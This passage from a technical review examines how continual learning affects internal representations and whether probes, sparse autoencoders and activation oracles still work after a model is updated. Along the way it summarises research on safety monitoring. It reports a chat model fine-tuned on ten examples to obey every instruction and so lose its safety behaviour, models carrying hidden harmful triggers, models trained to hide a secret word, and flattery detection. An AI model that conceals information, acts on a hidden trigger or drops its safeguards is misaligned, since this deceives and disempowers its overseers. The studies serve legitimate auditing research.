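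To test whether misalignment caused the forgetting, Masip and colleagues built new heads from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped with the others, so they conclude that fading caused most of the loss. If all the features had faded equally, the higher-scoring class would usually have stayed the same, so the old features must have faded relative to other activity in the layer. The conclusion also assumes that the crosscoder found the right features, and they call the results preliminary. Earlier layers gained capacity during training, and features overlapped more in a version with a shared head.

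### Do representations forget as much as outputs?

Many researchers took the high accuracy of fresh probes as a sign that cores resist forgetting. For instance, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, reported that representations often forget little even in networks with no protection. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that such results overlook how well a probe would have done before the network ever learned the task. They propose measuring relative forgetting:

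(accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a task has five classes, so guessing scores 20%. The network's accuracy rises from 20% to 90% during training on the task and later falls to 25%, a loss of 65 points. A probe scores 72% before training, 87% just after it and 73% later, a loss of only 14 points. But relative forgetting, the share of the gain that is later lost, is 93% in both cases, because the network lost 65 of the 70 points it gained and the probe lost 14 of 15.

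Hess and colleagues found something close to this when they trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, without any protection against forgetting. For all but the first few tasks, both the core and the output lost nearly everything they had gained from the task.

The first tasks seemed to be an exception, so Hess and colleagues tested whether the core had really retained them. They trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then compared probes on the two cores on that task. Immediately after the task, probes on the core that had learned it scored 12 to 23 points higher. By the end of the sequence, the lead had shrunk to 0.1 to 2.3 points for the nine tasks they tested, with standard errors of 0.4 to 1.5 points. The core's apparent memory of the first tasks was therefore mostly general knowledge that it could also have learned from the others.

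Forgetting also made the core less useful for new tasks. Hess and colleagues kept a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the combined representations of all the copies, which amounts to a core that never forgets. They compared this with ordinary training and four methods for reducing forgetting. The last column of the table shows the gain in probe accuracy on a twentieth, unseen task over a core with random weights.

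| Method | Probe accuracy just after each task, % | Improvement on the unseen task, points |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Copies of the network from every task | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Keeping the old outputs on new images | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| Separate weights for each task | 79.2 | 19.5 |

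Replay and Memory Aware Synapses, a penalty method related to EWC, both reduced relative forgetting, but neither clearly improved the core for the unseen task. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to give new images roughly the same scores for old classes as it did before, worked best of the four methods. Separate weights prevented forgetting completely but improved the core least, because what the network learned for one task was of little use for others. Freezing the parts that serve old tasks can therefore preserve performance on those tasks but leave the core less general.

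Hess's results do not contradict those of Lanzillotta and colleagues, because the two teams compare the old core with different baselines. If a probe can separate the old classes, a new head will work however the core came to separate them, which matters most to an engineer who only wants the old task to work again. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the core has kept anything it learned from that task. The pretrained cores in Lanzillotta's experiments may have shown so little deep forgetting partly because they could already separate many of the classes before continual training. Measuring relative forgetting in those cores would test this explanation.

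### Spurious forgetting in language models

Researchers can invent facts that a language model could not have learned from any other task. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

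To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts in the second half could not have relearned them from the first. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they fine-tuned the model after its first 150 training steps on the new people, and to 96% when they did so after the full training. They call the drop spurious forgetting because the model kept the facts but lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

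Spurious forgetting resembles shallow forgetting, but Zheng and colleagues tested for it by retraining the whole model, whereas a test for deep forgetting trains only a linear probe on a frozen core. Their result shows that the facts survived somewhere in the weights, but not that the last layer still represented them in a form that a new head could read.

Where the change occurs also complicates the idea that forgetting is a failure of the reader. In the image classifiers that Ramasesh and colleagues studied, the deeper layers caused most of the forgetting. Zheng and colleagues instead trace the loss of alignment mainly to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, where shifts in the representation start and then build up towards the output. In that case, the reader that no longer fits is all the layers above. By contrast, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious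 Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the loss to the first few tokens of an answer and argues that fine-tuning only the output layers can reverse it.

If forgetting starts in the bottom layers, freezing them should reduce it. The table shows accuracy on both sets of questions after training on the new people.

| Method | Old questions, % correct | New questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
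| No protection | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay with 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay with 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing raised accuracy on the old questions by 33 points without any old data, but did not recover more than half of the old performance. Even replay with half of the old data left accuracy well below the 96% that the model could recover. As in Lanzillotta's experiments, accuracy improved only slowly as more examples were stored.

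Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect with refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that teach a model to obey every instruction, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals brought the share back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. When they froze the bottom six layers during the harmful fine-tuning, the model complied with 1.2% of harmful requests, compared with 99.8% without freezing.

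Freezing worked less well when the new tasks required new facts. In an experiment on editing a model's knowledge, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%. Engineers can therefore freeze less of the core when it still has more to learn.

### Drift without forgetting

Representations can also change without any forgetting. Neuroscientists first described this in animals, whose neurons gradually respond differently to a familiar place or smell over days and weeks while behavior stays the same. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) define representational drift as a lasting change in the representation of a task with no change in performance on it. They argue that in artificial networks, drift can occur only with methods that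 do not explicitly prevent weights from changing.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested how different methods affect drift. They trained image classifiers on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each and, after every task, recorded the activations for the same images from the first task. With a replay buffer of 300 images per class, the networks kept high accuracy on old tasks, but their representations of the old images drifted further with each new task. Later layers drifted faster than early ones. CKA, which compares the similarities between images, stayed much higher than the correlation between each image's old and new activations, so the arrangement of the images relative to each other changed less than their individual positions.

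Si and Qin found the same in recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. The networks learned 18 tasks modeled on animal experiments, such as comparing two stimuli or responding after a delay. With replay, accuracy stayed at 95% or above in almost every test. But after 17 further tasks, the activations during an old task correlated at only 0.59 with the original ones. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than its pattern over time (about 0.43).

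EWC with a strong penalty nearly froze the image classifiers' representations, but those networks learned later tasks poorly. The penalty restricts the weights directly, so this result alone does not show that the lack of drift was the problem. Si and Qin therefore tried replay with a penalty on moving the first task's activations from their original values. Strengthening this penalty reduced the drift but made the networks learn new tasks less accurately. Accuracy on the first task stayed about the same, so keeping the old representation fixed made learning harder without improving memory.

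Si and Qin acknowledge that the penalty may restrict learning in other ways and that a better-designed one might interfere less. They also used the same task order throughout. Drift could help a network learn, or it could be a side effect of the weight changes that learning requires, which is van der Veldt and colleagues' view. In either case, replay trains the head along with the core, so the head can adjust to the drift. The steady accuracy in these experiments therefore does not show that a reader left unchanged since the first task would still work.

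## Do old probes still work on an updated model?

To test whether an old reader still works after an update, researchers have to leave the reader unchanged while the core changes. The result matters for model monitoring. An auditor who has trained a probe to detect harmful requests would like to keep using it when the developer releases a new version of the model, because replacing the probe requires labeled prompts and another round of training.

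Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran this test on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each had two successors. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with the larger model R1.

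The probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos trained it on the base model, then applied the same weights, offset and scaling to the successors. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, one request is about how to kill a Python process and another is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos always scored the probe on types of prompt that were left out of its training data.

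The table gives the probe's ROC-AUC as a fraction, so guessing scores 0.5. It also shows how far the safety direction rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the mean activation of the safe prompts to the mean activation of the unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
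|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The old probe worked about as well on every successor as on the model it was trained on, and larger rotations did not lead to larger losses. Given the uncertainty, a small loss is still possible, of up to 0.045 for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That limit may be slightly too low because the test folds share most of their training data.

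Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, which was not used to train the probes. It contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The AUC on the base models was lower, at 0.669 to 0.840, but applying the probes to a successor model again changed it little, by −0.015 to +0.053.

Distillation rotated the safety direction and 38 control directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built the controls from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

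### Why the probe tolerates the rotation

If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size in activation space, the best probe points along the safety direction. When fine-tuning rotates that direction by an angle θ, the distance between the clouds along the old probe shrinks to cos θ times its original length, while the spread within each cloud stays the same. The old probe would therefore keep cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models.

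To compare this with the measurements, one has to convert AUC into separation. For two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means lie d′ spreads apart, the formula is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe's AUC of 0.903 corresponds to a separation of 1.84. A new probe trained on the distilled model itself reached 0.923, or a separation of 2.02. The old probe therefore kept about 0.91 of the available separation, where the rotation predicts 0.86. Over all four distilled models, Tsatsos measured shares of 0.88 to 0.98.

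This is probably because a linear probe responds only to the component of an activation along its own weights, which need not point along the safety direction. Suppose the two classes differ by (1, 1), but the first coordinate is so noisy that the probe ignores it and learns the weights (0, 1). If fine-tuning changes the difference to (0.27, 1), the safety direction rotates by 30 degrees. The probe's average outputs for the two classes still differ by 1, so it separates them as well as before.

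The evidence for this explanation is weak. The old probe beat the prediction in all four distilled models, but the margin was clearly larger than the uncertainty only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the instruction-tuned models, the measured share was above the prediction twice and below it twice. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

The AUC scale also makes losses look small. In the Qwen2.5-14B example, losing 9% of the separation lowers the AUC by only 0.02.

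### Thresholds, wording and other limits

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a filter's decisions also depend on a threshold. Suppose two safe prompts score −1.0 and −0.3, two unsafe ones score 0.4 and 1.2, and the filter blocks everything above zero. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the order stays the same and the AUC is still perfect, but the filter now blocks the safe prompt that scored −0.3.

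Something like this probably happened in Tsatsos's experiments. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Thresholds also failed to carry over between test sets. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the base-model probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

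The high AUC on successors could partly reflect the wording of the prompts. A probe that mostly detects alarming words would transfer easily, because every model receives the same words. Tsatsos checked this with a classifier that used only the text. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, which is only 0.03 below the probe for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.20 below the one for Qwen2.5-32B. The transfer results on OR-Bench are therefore weaker evidence that the successors kept the base model's representation of harm.

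Tsatsos fed all the prompts to the models as raw text, so that base models and their successors processed identical tokens. Deployed chat models normally receive prompts in a special format, which could change their activations further. The study also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, the available models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of their base models. The old probes worked on these models, but this was a weak test because the activations had hardly changed.

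Tsatsos also cites earlier work with similar findings. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that linear probes trained on base models often transfer to instruction-tuned versions. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models with a hidden trigger for harmful behavior. A direction that detected the trigger in one of these models also worked in others built on the same base model but not in models with a different base, so sharing a base model seems to matter for transfer.

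### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Updating a model could disrupt an SAE more than a probe, because an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation and not just one property. In an early test, which Tsatsos summarizes, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of base models and applied them to the chat versions. They replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model.

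Such percentages make the transferred SAE look better than it is, because 0% is the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero. In Mistral-7B this raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so a score of 98.85% still means a loss of about 1.80. The test also excluded activations with unusually large norms, under 1% of the total, which the transferred SAE reconstructed badly. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed this, compared with the 800 million used to train the original SAE.

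The SAE trained on the base Gemma v1 2B model failed to transfer to the chat model, whose activations it reconstructed poorly. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma v1 2B's weights more than usual. On newer models, base SAEs have mostly transferred with moderate losses, as in Galichin and colleagues' work on feature drift.

Updates can also make a model smaller. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used a method called WANDA to remove half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. WANDA scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, so WANDA would delete it before a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 2, which scores 0.2.

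The old SAEs remained usable. In the residual stream at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma model, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and a newly trained one explained 88.3%. For the attention output, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%. Gupte and colleagues also tested whether they could use each SAE to change one attribute of an entity, such as a Nobel laureate's field, without changing its other attributes. In the residual stream, the new SAE did better on cities and the old one did better on laureates.

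The results for the MLP output are less reliable. The model's loss without any SAE should be the same in every column of the comparison, but it is 5.06 for the old SAE and 3.13 for the others, so the conditions apparently differed. Gupte and colleagues also pruned the old SAE, and removing a quarter of its weights changed the reconstructions little. They did not test the other common way to shrink a model, quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

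Reuse works less well when the data change along with the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. After LoRA adapted CLIP to images unlike those in ImageNet, an SAE trained on the original model had larger reconstruction errors, the classifier lost accuracy when it used the reconstructions, and the SAE's features responded less selectively to particular classes. A new SAE trained on the adapted model recovered much of the loss.

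An engineer might overlook this failure because people usually judge a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly. Those inputs can still look coherent when the feature has also become active on many unrelated ones. The CLIP paper therefore proposes a score that penalizes features that are active too broadly.

### Translating a reader into the new model

When an old reader no longer fits, engineers can try to translate it instead of training a new one. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this between 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, covering all 110 ordered pairs. Most of these pairs are much less alike than a model and its update, so the test is harder.

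They first ran the same prompts through both models. The rows of a matrix X hold the activations of the source model, where the reader comes from, and the rows of Y hold those of the target model, both with their means subtracted. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of W small. The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. This step needs no labels, only the same prompts in both models.

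Armstrong and colleagues most closely studied a reader called a refusal direction, δ, which they computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They translated it into the target model as δW, added it to the target's activations, and counted how many harmless requests the model then refused. Recovery is the resulting increase in refusals as a percentage of the increase from the target's own refusal direction at the same strength. If the target's own direction raised refusals from 2% to 62% and the translated one raised them from 2% to 32%, recovery would be 50%.

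| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery of refusal steering |
|---|---|
| 600 mathematics questions | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
| The same 5,400, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |

Random directions of the same strength, including random source directions put through the same kind of map, recovered at most 1%. This control matters because Syed (2026), whom Armstrong and colleagues cite, found that a direction mapped between model families changed behavior about as much as random directions did. Recovery averaged 102% but varied between runs. It was below 80% in 3% of the 500 runs with 32 extra prompts, and the worst run reached 44%.

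Extra prompts also improved two other readers. With general text alone, a sentiment probe for film reviews had 81.7% accuracy after translation. Adding 256 unlabeled reviews raised this to 89.6%, the same as the target's own probe. The second reader scored answers to multiple-choice questions by how correct they seemed, and its recovery on ARC, a set of science questions, rose from 16% to 88%. The general text already included 600 ARC questions, but without candidate answers, and this reader works on a question followed by an answer. The map apparently needs prompts in the same form as those the reader is meant for.

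### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences with a coverage score, which measures how much of a reader survives the ridge regression. The penalty λ shrinks the map in every direction where the training prompts vary little. If s is the sum of the squared training activations along one of their principal directions, the regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the reader's component there. The coverage score is the length of what remains, divided by the original length:

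c = ‖δ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX‖ / ‖δ‖

Suppose λ = 1 and the reader is (0.6, 0.8). The training prompts vary along the first direction, with s = 99, but not along the second. The regression keeps 99% of the first component and none of the second, leaving (0.594, 0) and a coverage of 0.59. If a few extra prompts raise s in the second direction to 9, the regression also keeps 90% of that component, and coverage rises to 0.93. A few prompts that vary along a missing direction can therefore raise coverage more than thousands of general ones.

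The paper proves that coverage limits the error, provided that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise. The angle θ between the translated reader and the target's own then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

on average over the noise. The factor κ is at least 1 and grows if the true relationship between the models shrinks the reader more than other directions. The general map had an average coverage of 0.88 for refusal, which in the best case of κ = 1 allows an angle of up to 28 degrees. With all 512 available harmful and harmless prompts added, coverage was 0.995 and the limit about 6 degrees.

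In the experiments, maps with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of refusal steering on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage only shows whether the prompts suffice. Once the prompts were fixed, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would work well together (correlation −0.05 for refusal with the general map), because κ differs between pairs.

Translation saves no work for refusal, because choosing harmful and harmless prompts already labels them. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction directly in the target model from the same 32 prompts, and it recovered 97%. Translation is more useful for correctness, because it doesn't require knowing which candidate answers are right. With 200 unlabeled questions, the translated reader recovered 88% on ARC, while the best direction they found in the target without labels did worse than using no reader.

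The closest match to a model update is a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Armstrong and colleagues translated readers across four such pairs, with one random seed. With the extra prompts, average recovery was 80% on ARC, 99% on the TruthfulQA question set and 101% for sentiment. They did not test refusal, because base models do not refuse reliably. These pairs may not need a map, since Tsatsos's probes worked without one. An auditor could try the old reader unchanged first and fit a map only if it fails.

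### Readers that answer in words

Some newer readers are language models themselves. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model it is meant to read and learns its task through LoRA. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

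h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so only the direction of v matters. An update that made activations longer without changing their direction would not affect the oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples, using only activations from the original model, to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts and predict nearby words. They then applied the oracle to fine-tuned copies of the model without retraining it and compared it with other methods that use a model's internals.

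The Taboo test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method. In a test with Llama-3.3-70B models that follow secret encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle also received differences between the activations of original and fine-tuned models, a type of input it had not been trained on. From its answers, an automated auditor could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The auditor did about as well with the oracle as with an existing method designed for such differences.

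The main objection is that the oracle might reconstruct the text the model was processing and answer from that, rather than from what fine-tuning had added. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. That text contains no clue to the person's favorite food, so a correct answer has to come from the changed weights or from a guess. Oracles averaged about 14% correct on the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model in the same role, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

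Oracles therefore read some of what fine-tuning adds but miss most of it. The low scores may be due to the mismatch between the oracle and the updated model, but the facts may also not have been clearly present in the activations. The fine-tuned models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about these people, though they answered over 80% of the open versions correctly. Training an oracle on the fine-tuned model would show how much the mismatch lowers the scores.

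A related reader, the natural language autoencoder, learns to describe an activation in words from which the activation can be rebuilt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied such readers unchanged to 12 models, three for each of four base models, each fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The three models with the same base received the same user message, so reconstructing that message could not reveal which word each was hiding, but hints in a model's own replies could have.

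A description can also contain the correct word by chance, if the reader tends to use that word anyway. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by counting how often the description of one fine-tuned model contains a word that belongs to another. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong model. But in the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models unrelated to that word, so finding it in a description was weak evidence.

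False answers are a problem even without an update, because oracles have not learned to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that asking several times helps. On a Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

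Bauer and colleagues also found a threshold problem like the one with Tsatsos's probes. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle almost always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%. Its relative confidence in "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Oracles they trained specially for a set of narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes. An old probe with a new threshold is therefore probably the better choice for a single known property, and an oracle is more useful when the auditor does not know what to look for.

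Each fine-tuned model in these tests had changed in only one or a few ways. Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a real chat model changes much more, and that their results don't show how well an oracle would work after such training.

Small trained adapters, much like Armstrong's linear maps, can also connect these readers to models they were not built for. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that one shared language model could describe activations from several models this way, although a model's own decoder generally did better. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), adapters passed SAE features from models with 1 and 4 billion parameters to a reader built for a 27-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, this reader gave better explanations than one trained specifically for that model on 24,000 examples. For the 4-billion-parameter model, whose own reader was already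 better, using the larger model's reader brought no improvement.

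## Does a retrained reader find the same features again?

The last section covered readers applied to a changed core. Even when the core stays exactly the same and researchers retrain only the reader, SAEs often don't find the same features every time.

In symbols, an SAE computes feature strengths z from an activation a, and a reconstruction â from z:

z = σ(Ea + b) and â = Dz + c

E is the encoder, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and σ makes most of the strengths zero and the rest positive. Training minimizes

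‖a − â‖² + αS(z)

where S penalizes the use of many features. In the older ReLU version, S is the sum of the strengths, known as an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty. Its σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

Two different dictionaries can meet this objective equally well. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane. Dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and dictionary B contains the same four directions rotated by 45 degrees. Dictionary A rebuilds the activation (3, 1) with strengths of 3 and 1, and B rebuilds it as 2.83 times (0.71, 0.71) plus 1.41 times (0.71, −0.71). Both rebuild every point in the plane exactly with at most two features, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero loss either way. Its random starting weights determine which dictionary it learns.

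An L1 penalty can favor one dictionary over the other. For the activation (1, 0), the strengths add up to 1 in A and 1.41 in B, while for (0.71, 0.71) they add up to 1.41 in A and 1 in B. If the activations lie mostly along a few directions, the penalty is lower for the dictionary that contains those directions. If they are spread evenly, the average penalty is the same for both.

### Matching features between runs

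Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Since an SAE's features have no fixed order, they matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

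Training runs shared 42% of their features for SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs slowly increased the proportion of features that had a match. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another run would find.

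The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, as the plane example would suggest. Earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

### Stable and unstable features

A feature that fails to reappear could be noise, or the new SAE could have represented the same part of activation space with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. In this setup, 45% to 52% of the features were stable,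 meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the criterion is looser and ignores the encoder, which can make a large difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In those SAEs, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but under 2% met Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

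Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstructions. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. This barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions, while removing the stable features did much more damage. According to automatically generated explanations, unstable features tended to respond to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and stable ones more often to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to".

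The unstable features of different SAEs also occupied much the same part of activation space. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the directions learned for them covered a similar subspace across runs.

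This answers Paulo and Belrose's result only in part. Most of what an SAE contributes to reconstruction comes from features that other runs also find, and a missing feature may still be present as a combination of others. But 38% to 47% of the features were neither stable nor unstable, and the unstable ones spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so we learn little about any one of them from the subspace they share. The removal tests also average over ordinary text, so removing a rare feature that matters in only a few situations would barely change the result. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data show one possible cause of instability, which may not explain every unstable feature.

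Stability across training runs tests features in a way that explanations alone do not. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still had high-scoring explanations, but few of the features reappeared from run to run.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

More training does not eliminate unstable features. In Gerasimov's main setup, their share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE helps more but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The table compares SAE types with similar numbers of active features on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

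| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU version is the most reproducible, but it leaves about 1.5 times as much variance unexplained as TopK.

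Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to obtain one.

Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, a small penalty on the squared weights of the SAE. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features common to different runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. A feature counts as live if its encoder and decoder vectors still point in roughly the same direction. The penalty left few live features, only 1,699 of 16,384 with k = 40, so the number of shared features grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

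Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering the model by adding single features to its activations. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, counting only features with a valid explanation. But 115 of the 300 features sampled with the penalty had no valid explanation, and counting those as failures lowers the rate from 13.0% to 8.0%. They suspect that the penalty works mainly by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare it with an ordinary SAE of that size.

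An unstable dictionary might be acceptable if its features had the same effects in every run. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) claim something like this in *PHYSSAE* for networks trained to solve physics equations. They trained three SAEs on each network and matched their features. The average cosine was only 0.35, while random dictionaries of the same size would reach about 0.27 if each feature were paired with its closest match. They then subtracted single features from a network's activations. On average, 80% of the resulting change in output fell within 32% of the equation's domain for SAE features and 59% for principal components, which are the main directions of variation in data.

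Patil and colleagues conclude that this localization is stable even though the features are not. Their experiment does not establish this, because it compared different networks with one SAE each, rather than several SAEs on the same network. They report standard deviations below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their table gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities. In addition, the measure captures only how concentrated an effect is, not whether it occurs in the same place.

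### Probes that agree but point in different directions

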